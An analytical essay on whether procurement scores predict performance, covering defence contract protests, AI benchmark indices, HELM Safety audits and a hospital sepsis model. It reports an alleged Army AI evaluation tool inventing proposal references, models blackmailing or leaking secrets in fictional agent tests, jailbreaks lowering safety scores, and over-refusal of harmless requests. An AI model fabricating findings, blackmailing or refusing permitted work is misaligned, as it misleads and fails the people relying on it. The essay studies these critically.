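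Neither calculation measures how much better CETA's offer was. Edwards and Nash (2022) point out in *Numerical Scoring in Source Selection* that the scores are only labels on an ordinal scale, so percentages of them mean nothing. On five of the six criteria, CETA scored 4, 5, 5, 4 and 4, and R&K scored 3, 4, 3, 3 and 3. The unweighted totals are 22 and 16, a lead of 37.5%. If the Air Force had numbered the same three categories 1, 2 and 3, the totals would have been 12 and 6, a lead of 100%.

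GAO, which also hears protests from losing bidders, found the evaluators' judgments of the two offers reasonable. It upheld R&K's protest because nobody had compared the actual strengths and weaknesses of the offers before choosing the more expensive one. The official who made the decision did not mention R&K in the decision statement. GAO holds that ratings of any kind are "merely guides for intelligent decisionmaking", a principle Edwards and Nash trace back to 1973. In an earlier case, *B-411916.2*, the agency had based its award entirely on a mechanical comparison of total technical scores and overhead rates, and GAO upheld that protest too.

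These cases are public because a losing bidder complained in each one. Other buyers may have followed a total score just as mechanically without leaving a record, but this is an inference.

A high score can still win a contract lawfully. In a 1994 decision that Edwards and Nash quote, GAO required the selecting official to work out what a difference in scores might mean for performance, and what it would cost to take advantage of that difference. These steps resemble the last two in Kane's argument, from the test to the field and from the field to the decision. But GAO asks whether the official's explanation was reasonable, not whether the scores have predicted performance. Edwards and Nash call the Air Force competition an essay-writing contest, because the companies earned their points by showing their understanding on paper. A thorough comparison of the essays might have satisfied GAO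 while giving the Air Force little information about the service it would receive.

Courts also review how agencies explain their evaluations. Perry (2026), in *COFC Reminds Army to Sufficiently Document its Technical Evaluation*, reports that the US Court of Federal Claims blocked an Army order in January 2026 because the Army had not explained its technical evaluation well enough for a judge to review it. The law firm Pillsbury describes a July 2025 ruling in which the same court found a Navy system for rating past performance arbitrary.

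Many agencies responded to the protests of the 1970s and 1980s by replacing points with colours and adjectives. A 1982 law review article quoted by Edwards and Nash observed that subjective ratings had drawn far fewer protests than numerical formulas, and that the Air Force seemed to think colours left officials more discretion. Being harder to challenge does not make a rating more valid. Green and Blue are ordinal, just as 4 and 5 are, although they discourage people from calculating percentages.

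Under DoD's Source Selection Procedures, issued in August 2022, evaluators rate technical proposals by colour and adjective, and the top rating is Blue, or Outstanding. The Army's supplement to the federal rules went further and barred officials from expressing the relative importance of factors in points or percentages. The Air Force order probably came under the looser rules for orders placed under an existing contract.

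The general rules have since changed. The old Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) allowed any rating method, and its Subpart 15.3 required a solicitation to state every significant factor and its relative importance, but not the method. A vendor could therefore know that security counted for more than price without knowing how evaluators would turn evidence of security into a rating.

The government began rewriting the FAR in 2025, the year DoD also began calling itself the Department of War. DoD adopted the new Part 15, which covers negotiated contracts, from 16 March 2026 through its *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 15* (2026). A General Services Administration (GSA) summary lists the statutes on evaluation factors among the requirements that remain. One change reduces the formal role of ratings. Officials used to negotiate with "all of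 the most highly rated proposals", but now they choose the ones they consider "best suited for further negotiation". In *FAR Part 15 Is (Almost) Overhauled*, Edwards and Nash consider the new emphasis on negotiation the most interesting part of the rewrite.

DoD's version also replaced *PGI 215.3*, the guidance that told contracting officers to use the 2022 procedures. Officers must now confirm which procedures govern each purchase.

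The new DoD rules do require officials to consider one kind of composite score. Contracting officers must use assessments of price risk and supplier risk from the Supplier Performance Risk System, a DoD database, as just one part of the award decision. The supplier assessment condenses a company's record into an overall score, which rates the company rather than its products.

The FAR mostly does not apply to production other-transaction agreements, and GAO reviews them only narrowly, so DoD can tie an order to a score more directly than it could in an ordinary competition. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet II*, DoD planned to make the second round of drone awards through these agreements. It also uses them to buy AI.

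### A lawsuit over AI in bid evaluation

In an ordinary competition, ratings summarise the strengths and weaknesses that evaluators find in each offer. Washington Technology's *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award* (2026) describes a lawsuit that the contractor Trax International filed in the Court of Federal Claims in late July 2026. Trax had lost a contract for support services at White Sands Missile Range to a rival whose offer, at roughly $450 million, was $29.4 million more expensive. It alleges that the Army let an AI tool do some of the evaluators' work, and that the tool did it badly.

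Trax claims that the tool invented references to its proposal, that this produced a false weakness, and that nobody on the evaluation board checked it. It also says the Army's records do not show whether people or the tool credited the rival with strengths. Trax wants the court to order a new evaluation.

These are one side's allegations, and GAO had denied Trax's protest in May. The Army conceded that the record does not support one of the weaknesses it had found, but this does not show that AI caused the mistake or that correcting it would have changed the award. The Army declined to comment on the litigation, and the case was still pending in August 2026. GAO did not rule on the facts of an earlier complaint of this kind, by the contractor Salient CRGT, because it considered the allegations abandoned and dismissed them in January 2026.

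DoD has said in several recent solicitations that it uses AI to help evaluate bids, but a bidder cannot easily show which findings came from the tool. Federal News Network's *Lawsuit over Army’s use of AI in contract award could increase transparency* suggests that the suit could affect how agencies document and disclose such use. If Trax is right, the fault occurred before anyone assigned a rating, so a better rating method would not have corrected it.

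### Dashboards and budgets

People who manage many programmes want one display of how ready everything is. Draper-Amason (2026), in *AI-Infused Integrated Digital Maturity Pathway (IDMP) User-Story Framework for Defense Acquisition Transformation*, argues that acquisition leaders lack a way to combine the separate readiness scales for technology, manufacturing, integration and people. The project is building a prototype that uses AI to convert short statements of what an engineer or manager needs into maturity levels and readiness assessments, which experts then review. The preliminary findings, mainly from two workshops, are evidence of what the staff find difficult, but not that the assessments are correct. The system readiness level had a similar start, and engineers were using it before anyone had settled whether its arithmetic made sense.

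Congress already uses readiness ratings when it decides how much money defence needs. DoD's AI strategy, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued on 9 January 2026, ties funding to measures more directly. The Department of War (2026) orders its Chief Digital and AI Office to develop measures of system usage and mission impact. Decisions about what to fund in future and what to retire are to rest "principally" on those measures.

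| What the strategy tells offices to measure or require | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Deployment velocity | Speed |
| Operational cycle time | Speed |
| Deployment of new models within 30 days of public release | Speed |
| Adoption rates | Adoption |
| System usage | Adoption |
| Mission impact | Performance, depending on the definition |
| Model "objectivity" | A property of the model's answers |

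The 30-day limit and the objectivity benchmarks are also primary criteria for buying models. The AI office is to "track and rank" a further set of projects by speed and impact. A single ranking on both measures needs a rule for weighing speed against impact, and the strategy does not give one.

Most of these measures would not distinguish a good system from a bad one. A tool can spread quickly because commanders order people to use it, and staff may use it often because its first answer is usually wrong. Mission impact is the exception, but the strategy leaves the AI office to define it.

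Speed matters in itself if delay leaves troops with worse tools than their opponents have. Hegseth's memo makes this argument and says the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". It also lists testing and certification among the areas where the department must remove "blockers". A buyer may share these priorities, but a measure of speed is still not evidence that a system works. A model that reaches troops within 30 days of its release has also had at most a month of public use.

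Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth as saying that the velocity measures "will become the new benchmarks for programs across the department". Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, notes that the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 also imposes binding requirements, so programme managers cannot attend to speed alone. The strategy is recent, and its text contains an instruction about funding but does not show that any programme has yet gained or lost money because of these measures.

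### How people adapt to a score

Once money depends on a number, people have a reason to change the number. The American psychologist Donald Campbell wrote in 1976 that the more officials use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, the more subject it becomes to "corruption pressures" and the more likely it is to distort the process it is supposed to monitor. In one of Campbell's examples, schools in Texarkana, on the border of Texas and Arkansas, bought teaching from a contractor whose pay depended on pupils' test scores, and the contractor taught the pupils answers to items on the test. In another, from Vietnam, counting enemy dead gave units a new goal of having bodies to count.

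The British economist Charles Goodhart had made a narrower point in 1975, about the Bank of England's attempts to control the money supply. He wrote that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later paraphrased this into the familiar version, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target.

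Goodhart's point applies even when no one is dishonest. Suppose that vendors with complete manuals have usually had better software, because both come from careful engineering. If the army starts awarding points for manuals, every vendor will hire technical writers. The manuals will be real and the scores accurate, but good manuals will no longer indicate good software. An audit could catch the Texarkana contractor, but not these vendors. The army would have to compare scores with performance again to discover the change.

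*Lying to Ourselves* (2015), by Wong and Gerras, both professors at the US Army War College, describes how false reporting can become routine. They talked to officers of various ranks and found that many regularly certified that they had met requirements when they had not. They attributed this mainly to an impossible workload. An earlier study by Wong had counted 297 days of mandatory training that company commanders had to fit into 256 available days. Headquarters still expected every unit to report compliance, so officers signed. They used phrases such as "checking the box" that made it feel less like lying. Wong and Gerras concluded that many had become "ethically numb".

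Their evidence comes from conversations, so it cannot show how often reports were false. It also does not explain any particular rating, such as the upgrades by Navy commanders, who may have had good reasons. But it weakens the assumption that people in an honest profession will report honestly. Reducing the workload might also help, because officers with fewer requirements would have less reason to pretend.

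A measure can stay useful even when vendors are under pressure to score well on it. In the first drone Gauntlet, only 24% of the drones flew 10 km, according to officials quoted by Harper. In the second, all 11 models that operators evaluated at long distance reached 15 km. The companies knew that range would count, and the easiest way to score well was to build a drone that flies further. The entrants differed between the two events, so the test may not account for all of the improvement. Still, a target is fairly safe when a vendor can meet it only by improving what the buyer cares about, and much less safe when the vendor can meet it with better paperwork or by choosing which results to submit.

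### The best of ten

A vendor can gain several points by chance, without improving or falsifying anything. Suppose a company has ten variants of a vehicle finder, each with a true score of 75, and every laboratory run adds a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. One variant, run once, will score 75 on average. If the company runs all ten once and submits only the highest result, the submitted score will average about 78.1.

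The largest of ten independent errors from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above zero, which is about 3.1 points when the standard deviation is 2 points. The overstatement grows with the number of variants, but more and more slowly.

| Equally good variants tried | Average overstatement of the best result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 1.1 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points |
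| 27 | 4.0 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points |

Three points can be enough to beat a better product. If a rival has a product with a true score of 77 and tests it once, the company with ten variants will still get the higher score about two times in three.

The advantage disappears, on average, if the buyer tests the winning variant again, because the second run has a fresh error and its expected score is 75. Averaging four independent runs of each variant would halve the typical error and reduce the overstatement to about 1.5 points. This calculation covers only errors that differ between variants. An easy set of test images would raise all ten scores together, and choosing the best would not magnify that error.

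*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh and colleagues, reports that some AI companies could test many variants of a model privately on Chatbot Arena and publish the score of only one. Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks language models by asking users to vote between two anonymous answers. The paper found that Meta had tested 27 variants before it released its Llama 4 models. Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a model, which received different scores, with other models ranked between them.

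The website's operators disputed parts of the analysis. They argued that voting continues after a model's release, so new votes gradually correct a score that started too high by luck. This defence is reasonable where voting continues, but a buyer who copies the score into a procurement file on the day of release is relying on the uncorrected score.

Llama 4's high score also had a simpler problem: it belonged to a different product from the one on offer. Meta entered an experimental variant, tuned for conversation, on the public leaderboard, where it ranked second. That score may have been accurate for the variant, but the version that people could download ranked far lower on the same leaderboard.

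### Choosing without common numbers

Without scores as a common measure, a purchase may depend on the most senior person in the room, on which company can afford lobbyists, or on who gives the best sales presentation. Those influences are untested too, and they are harder to see. Decision analysts quoted by Edwards and Nash also argue that numbers make subjective judgments easier to combine, and that imprecise numbers can often lead to firm conclusions.

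The first Gauntlet supports this reply. Axios described Skycutter as a company that had been "flying well under the radar", and concluded that innovation exists outside the big-money circles in Silicon Valley and Washington. As an unfamiliar foreign company, Skycutter might otherwise have struggled to get a meeting with the right officials, but it beat better-known American rivals in a contest with common missions and published points. The result doesn't validate the weights behind the 99.3 score, but an informal choice would have had no weights to examine.

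Written scores also give losing bidders something to challenge. R&K could challenge the Air Force's reasoning because the evaluation board had recorded its totals and percentages. Trax complains that it cannot tell whether a person or a machine gave its rival credit.

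## Do overall scores for AI models measure what their names say?

A losing bidder can at least question a score that an agency calculated itself, but buyers of language models often start from scores that someone else calculated and published. Suppose the procurement officer now wants an assistant that answers soldiers' questions from maintenance manuals and writes small programs for the supply depot. Public websites list an "intelligence" or "safety" index for many of the candidate models, and the officer would like to assume that each index measures the quality it is named after.

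### From questions to an index

The Intelligence Index is a current capability index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 combines nine tests in four categories, each weighted 25%: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge.

The tests score answers differently. Several use the share of tasks a model gets right. A test of office automation gives partial credit, but a task scores zero if the model does anything the task prohibits. For AA-Briefcase, which imitates long business projects, other AI models grade and compare the finished work, and the results become an Elo rating, as in chess. The firm subtracts 500 from that rating and divides by 2,000. The test has a weight of 15% in an index that runs to 100, so a rating of 1,000 becomes 0.25 and adds 3.75 points. A lead of 200 rating points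 adds 1.5 points to the index. If the firm had divided by 1,000 instead, the same lead would add 3 points.

The final step is an average. Raschka lists the category scores of Mistral Large 4, a model from the French company Mistral, as 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general knowledge:

(40.6 + 18.9 + 13.0 + 31.7) / 4 = 26.05

Mistral's model has a published total of 26.0. A model that scored 26 in every category would have the same total, but the officer would probably prefer Mistral's model for the manuals and the other model for the programs.

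Totals are comparable only within one version of the index. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in August that scores had risen slightly after it upgraded its grading models, although the ranking stayed much the same.

Stanford University's HELM Safety uses a simpler formula, the plain average of a model's scores on five datasets, each on a scale from 0 to 1 (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024).

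| Dataset | What the model faces | Who grades the answers |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Multiple-choice questions that invite a social stereotype | Nobody; there is one right answer |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 plainly harmful requests | Two AI models |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests of several kinds | Two AI models |
| AnthropicRedTeam | Attempts to draw out harmful replies | Two AI models |
| XSTest | Harmful requests, and harmless ones that look harmful | Two AI models |

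The two graders, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, were also among the 24 models in the first ranking, so each helped grade its own answers. Kaiyom and colleagues chose them for practical reasons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which ranked first, gave a usable grade for only 73% of one model's HarmBench answers, mostly because it refused to grade harmful text.

### The audit of HELM Safety

In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (October 2026), Stewart, Botter and colleagues audited this index by applying statistical methods from educational testing to results for 81 models. Following Borsboom and colleagues' requirement that an attribute must exist before a test can measure it, they looked for the most promising candidate, a general tendency to refuse harmful requests. HELM Safety's makers had not explicitly proposed this construct, but four of their five datasets seem to aim at something like it.

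Scores on three of those four datasets barely differed between models. Mean pass rates on SimpleSafetyTests, AnthropicRedTeam and the harmful part of XSTest were between 0.92 and 0.94, because almost every model passed almost every question. Such datasets might still reveal a weak model, but among these 81 models they add nearly the same amount to every total and hardly affect the ranking. Only HarmBench, with a mean pass rate of 0.67, had enough variation to study.

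HarmBench has three types of question. In the audit's data, 199 questions were direct requests for something harmful, 99 put the request in a longer context, and 100 asked the model to reproduce copyrighted text. Stewart and colleagues counted an answer as a pass only if both graders gave it full marks.

Models may do better on one group of questions than another simply because that group is easier. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, separates this explanation from the possibility that the groups measure different things. It gives every model an ability and every question a difficulty and a discrimination, which is how sharply the question divides stronger models from weaker ones. In the basic form:

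Probability of a pass = σ(discrimination × (ability − difficulty))

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

| Model's ability | Chance of passing, discrimination 0.5 | Chance of passing, discrimination 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One unit below the question's difficulty | 38% | 12% |
| Equal to it | 50% | 50% |
| One unit above it | 62% | 88% |

If the answers depend on a single tendency to refuse, one ability score per model should predict them well. If models that refuse direct requests often reproduce song lyrics, while models that comply with direct requests often refuse to reproduce them, no single score will fit both groups of questions, and each model will need several.

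To compare these possibilities, Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the pass-or-fail results, fitted each statistical model to the rest and used it to forecast the hidden ones. They scored the forecasts by log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecast gave to the actual result. A forecast of a 90% chance of passing scores 0.11 if the AI model passes and 2.30 if it fails, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily. Forecasting a 67% chance of passing for every answer would score about 0.63 on average. The last column below converts each log-loss back into a typical probability for the true result.

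| Statistical model | Log-loss on hidden answers | Typical probability for the true result |
|---|---|---|
| Best with one ability per model | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three abilities, one for each type of question | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven abilities, one for each topic of harm | 0.255 | 77% |

Models with three abilities predicted better than models with one in all five random divisions of the data. Extra complexity does not explain the advantage, because the best one-ability model had more adjustable values (1,275 against 1,039). Models with seven abilities predicted only slightly better than those with three, so the audit shows that one ability is too few but does not establish the right number.

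Much of the difference may come from the copyright questions. Models' abilities on direct and contextual requests correlated 0.785 with each other, but their ability on copyright questions correlated only 0.451 with the first and 0.603 with the second. Stewart and colleagues suggest that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on what it memorised in training. When they removed the copyright questions, two abilities still beat one in every division, but the scores were close (0.278 against 0.293), a difference of about one percentage point in the typical probability. That comparison also used a basic one-ability model. On the full set, a version that allowed a minimum chance of passing did far better than the basic one (0.322 against 0.470), and it might have closed some of this smaller gap too.

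The audit refutes the claim that a HarmBench score measures only one tendency, but not the weaker claim that models with high scores generally refuse more. Stewart and colleagues accept that a composite score can still rank models by overall safety for some purposes.

### Comparing developers

In a second test, Stewart and colleagues checked whether it matters who built a model. If the answers depend on one tendency, two models that have it to the same degree should be equally likely to pass any given question. Only OpenAI, with 21 models, and Anthropic, with 11, had enough models to compare. The researchers matched the models on estimated ability and flagged the questions on which the two companies' models still differed. They set the threshold so that chance alone would produce one or more flags only about 5% of the time.

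| Basis for matching the models | Questions flagged, first method | Questions flagged, second method |
|---|---|---|
| One overall ability | 13 | 17 |
| Ability on the same type of question | 1 | 2 |
| Ability on the same topic of harm | 2 | 5 |

The flags suggest that the two companies' models have different strengths, which the overall score blends together. As this explanation predicts, most of the flags disappear when models are matched on narrower abilities. But the scores for those abilities come from the same questions that the method is checking, so matching on them may also hide real differences between the companies. Four of the flags that remained under the second method concerned cybercrime, a topic on which a defence buyer might want a separate score anyway. The flags do not show that either company's models are safer. The raw pass rates were close, at 0.866 for OpenAI and 0.889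 for Anthropic, and a comparison of closed models with openly downloadable ones produced no flags even though their pass rates were 0.776 and 0.507.

Eighty-one models is a small sample for 398 questions, and the effective sample is even smaller because models from the same company share training methods and data. The grades also carry any biases of the two AI graders, and HarmBench's original scoring method might have produced a different pattern. The models were those on Stanford's leaderboard, the newest of them from late 2025. According to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, the whole project entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, so the leaderboard may not include the models an officer is choosing among this winter.

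### Refusing, over-refusing and telling the truth

The audit examined results within one dataset, while Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) compared results across eight in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They estimated each model's ability on each dataset and looked for the fewest underlying factors that would reproduce the correlations among 134 models. One factor explained 47% of the variance. Three factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%.

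Refusal strictness looks fairly solid. Models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, another refusal dataset, correlated 0.89. This result favours a single refusal tendency more than the audit does, but the two are compatible if models differ mostly in how strict they are and less in what they are strict about.

Models that are stricter about harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, which is a problem for a safety index. Scores on both datasets correlated between −0.67 and −0.77 with scores on a third, which rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a separate set of 53 models. Suppose one assistant scores 95 for refusing harmful requests and 55 for answering harmless ones, and another scores 70 and 80. Both average 75, even though the first might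 refuse to tell a bomb disposal team how a fuse works and the second might tell anyone who asks.

The truthfulness factor had almost no correlation with refusal strictness (0.01), though its name is approximate because it also includes a dataset of harmful requests. Still, a high refusal score gives the officer little reason to think the assistant will quote the right torque for a wheel nut.

### What benchmark makers report

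The evidence that AI benchmarks are valid is often weak. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. A keyword search of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published up to 2024, found 2,189 candidates. An AI model and then human reviewers narrowed these down, and 29 experts coded those that remained.

| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
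| Benchmarks whose makers define what they measure | 78.2% |
| Definitions that are contested, among those given | 47.8% |
| Benchmarks that target a composite of several abilities | 61.2% |
| Benchmarks with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Benchmarks whose makers offer evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

The first two rows together mean that only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. The figure in the last row is based on a loose standard, since it includes makers who only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The coding involved judgment, and when two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was moderate (0.52, corrected for chance). The sample leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, and everything since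 2024.

*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) covers more recent work on AI agents, models that carry out tasks in several steps with software tools. Of 55 papers on evaluating agents, 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between graders. The correction matters because two graders who each passed 90% of answers at random would agree 82% of the time. Caban chose the papers to cover known kinds of failure, so 26 out of 55 is not an estimate for the whole field. The count itself is dependable because Caban and three AI models coded the papers independently and agreed closely (0.834 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

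Caban also argues that faults multiply. A test that keeps 70% of the valid signal when its makers write the tasks, 80% when they simulate the users and 75% when they grade the results would keep at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 42%. Caban offers this as a rule of thumb, and it assumes that the faults are independent and that validity can be expressed as a percentage. It is also of little use for tests graded by a fixed rule, because there is no second grader to compare results with. Fixed rules can still grade wrongly, and Caban cites a study in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks in an airline booking test.

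### The case for a general capability score

Overall capability scores have better evidence behind them than these criticisms might suggest. Models that rank high on one benchmark tend to rank high on others, which would be unlikely if each benchmark mostly measured its own quirks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of its benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

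Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used this pattern to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Their formula is a close relative of item response theory, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions:

Score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The method predicts a score of 50% when a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty. Only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible model-benchmark pairs had a result, but overlaps among those results let the method compare models that had no benchmark in common. One capability number per model accounted for an average of 71% of the variance in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40.

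The capability number also predicted models' time horizons, a measure from outside the 38 benchmarks. Another organisation, METR, had estimated these time horizons, which describe the tasks a model can complete by how long they take a person. Ho and colleagues fitted a line on about 60% of the models with a known time horizon and checked it on the rest. The capability number explained 85% of the variance, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. This is the kind of evidence Cronbach and Meehl asked for, although time horizons also come from tests rather than ordinary work.

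A buyer should discount these correlations somewhat. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart rank in the same order on almost any test, which pushes correlations up. The officer is choosing among models released within a few months of each other, and benchmarks may agree much less about these, as Sha and Zhao found for well-known models.

It is also uncertain what the general score measures. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in benchmark scores is largely a proxy for model size. Kearns's alternative statistical model, in which size influences several distinct capabilities, predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than methods that extract capabilities directly from the scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds one component that captures about half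 the variance and a second, of borderline significance, that separates Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. Claude models did better than their general level would predict on tasks that require acting through software, and worse on vision and advanced mathematics.

Epoch AI's essay offers two explanations for the dominant component. A single deep ability may lie behind all the tests, or developers may work on many separate abilities because customers want them all. The scores would look much the same either way, but a model's performance on the officer's maintenance manuals might differ. A deep ability should carry over to an unusual task that no developer has trained for, whereas a bundle of separately trained skills might not cover it. The essay takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the second explanation.

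Evidence that an overall score is valid does not show that its component scores measure distinct abilities. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings on "reasoning" benchmarks agreed with rankings on "knowledge" benchmarks about as closely as rankings within each group agreed with one another. A vendor's claim to have the best reasoning may therefore show only that its model is strong overall. However, the 53 models in the study ranged from very small to very large, which makes a general factor more likely to appear, and finer differences could still matter when comparing shortlisted models.

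### Does a safety score measure something other than capability?

If capable models do well on almost every test, they may also do well on those labelled as safety tests. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren and colleagues, compared dozens of models and found that many safety benchmarks correlated highly with general capability. A developer could therefore engage in safetywashing by presenting an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety. The paper also warned that a low correlation with capability does not show that a benchmark is good.

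Later work supports both points. In the study by Desai and colleagues, rankings on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour tended to agree more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another. One of the bias benchmarks, BBQ, is among the five datasets in HELM Safety. In a typical BBQ question, Maria and John go to the gym, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model that picks John may be prejudiced or may just be bad at reasoning. HELM Safety uses BBQ's accuracy score, which agreed more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other measures of bias.

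Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks with the same name often ranked models differently. Within each of three categories (refusal, bias and detecting unsafe content), correlations between benchmarks were frequently near or below zero. The benchmarks may still be sound, because "bias" may cover several unrelated faults. Whether two benchmarks shared an answer format and type of grader predicted the similarity of their rankings better than whether they were described as measuring the same thing.

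For AI agents, how closely a safety score tracks capability depends on the formula used to calculate it. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model whether stored records of an agent's actions are safe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model flags with the share of its flags that are correct. Across 20 models, F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with scores on a test of general knowledge. The share of safe records that a model recognised as safe, calculated from the same answers, had a correlation of only 0.16 with those scores.

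Another weakness of F1 is that a program can outscore real models by answering "unsafe" every time. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, such a program gets 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

Another of the four, AgentHarm, gives models harmful tasks and scores them as 1 minus the share of each task they complete. A model that attempts a harmful task and fails can therefore score as well as one that refuses. The highest score, 0.89, went to Llama 3.1 8B, one of the least knowledgeable models in the comparison. But the least knowledgeable model scored only 0.35, so a lack of knowledge does not by itself produce a high score.

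Some safety results agree even after adjusting for capability. Wang and colleagues adjusted for general knowledge and found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and a separate test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. With only 19 models, the plausible range was wide, from 0.17 to 0.97, but the result is still evidence that both tests measure willingness to help with harm. More capable models can also be less safe. Among 21 models, the more knowledgeable ones tended to do worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks of secrets in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44).

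Correlations from small samples of models can easily mislead. Wang and colleagues saw an apparent trade-off between AgentHarm scores and the ability to recognise safe records with seven models, a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was +0.02 with 18 models.

### What a buyer may infer

The officer can use a capability index to draw up a shortlist. A model with a much higher index will probably do better on most written tasks of the kinds tested, and many benchmarks and METR's time horizons support this inference. A lead of a point or two justifies very little, since changing the divisor for one test or using new graders can move scores by that much. When models are close, the category scores are more useful than the total, and a trial on the army's own manuals is more useful than either.

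What a buyer can infer from an overall score also depends on the type of product. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may score low on its capabilities index despite being very good in their own field. The Artificial Analysis index mainly tests models on English text. Neither index would be a sensible way to choose software that finds vehicles in drone video.

A safety index supports weaker conclusions, and a low score is more informative than a high one. Kaiyom and colleagues write that HELM Safety cannot designate a model as safe, but can help people find ways it is unsafe. For instance, GPT-4 Turbo agreed to write an email persuading strangers to send the user money, although it refused every other request in SimpleSafetyTests. Such an answer is a good reason to question a vendor. Correct refusals of obvious requests, even a hundred of them, are weak evidence about how a model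 handles disguised ones. When Kaiyom and colleagues gave nine models HarmBench requests with an automated jailbreak added, scores fell by 26% on average and the ranking changed. Claude 3 Haiku dropped from second to fourth, and Llama 3 8B rose from sixth to third. An officer who expects hostile users should ask for scores under attack, and for separate refusal and over-refusal figures.

The word "safety" also means something different to the officer. HELM Safety covers violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception, mostly harms a user might ask a model to help with. A maintenance assistant is more likely to injure someone by giving a well-meaning soldier the wrong instruction for a brake line. None of the five datasets tests for that, so two assistants could have the same safety index even if one made this mistake ten times as often as the other.

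## Does a high score predict safe performance in use?

A score can accurately measure the property it is named for and still mislead an officer about how the system will perform in service. Conditions in the field may differ from those in the test, and people may use the system in ways the testers never tried. Some failures are so rare that a test of ordinary size will probably miss them, although they may be the ones that kill somebody. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) lists similar requirements for a safety test: enough trials, inputs that represent real use, and results that hold beyond the inputs tested.

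Much of the best evidence on predictive validity comes from hospitals, which record both what a system predicted and what later happened to the patient.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 the software company Epic Systems released a model that scores every patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so guessing would give 0.5.

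*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested a sepsis prediction model on the records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019, and found an AUC of 0.63.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false. It was most useful when it flagged patients who had not received antibiotics in time, but it did this for only 183 patients, or 7% of those with sepsis.

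Karandeep Singh, one of the University of Michigan researchers, explained the discrepancy in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had calculated its figure correctly, but it had identified sepsis from billing records and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The researchers used a clinical definition and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Epic's figure therefore measured how well the model predicted sepsis that doctors would recognise, but the hospital wanted warnings about sepsis they had not yet noticed. A vendor's accurate score can mislead a buyer in this way even if the model is tested in the same place it will be used.

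The model's performance also varied with where it was tested. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external tests of this first version gave AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

### What changed in the second version

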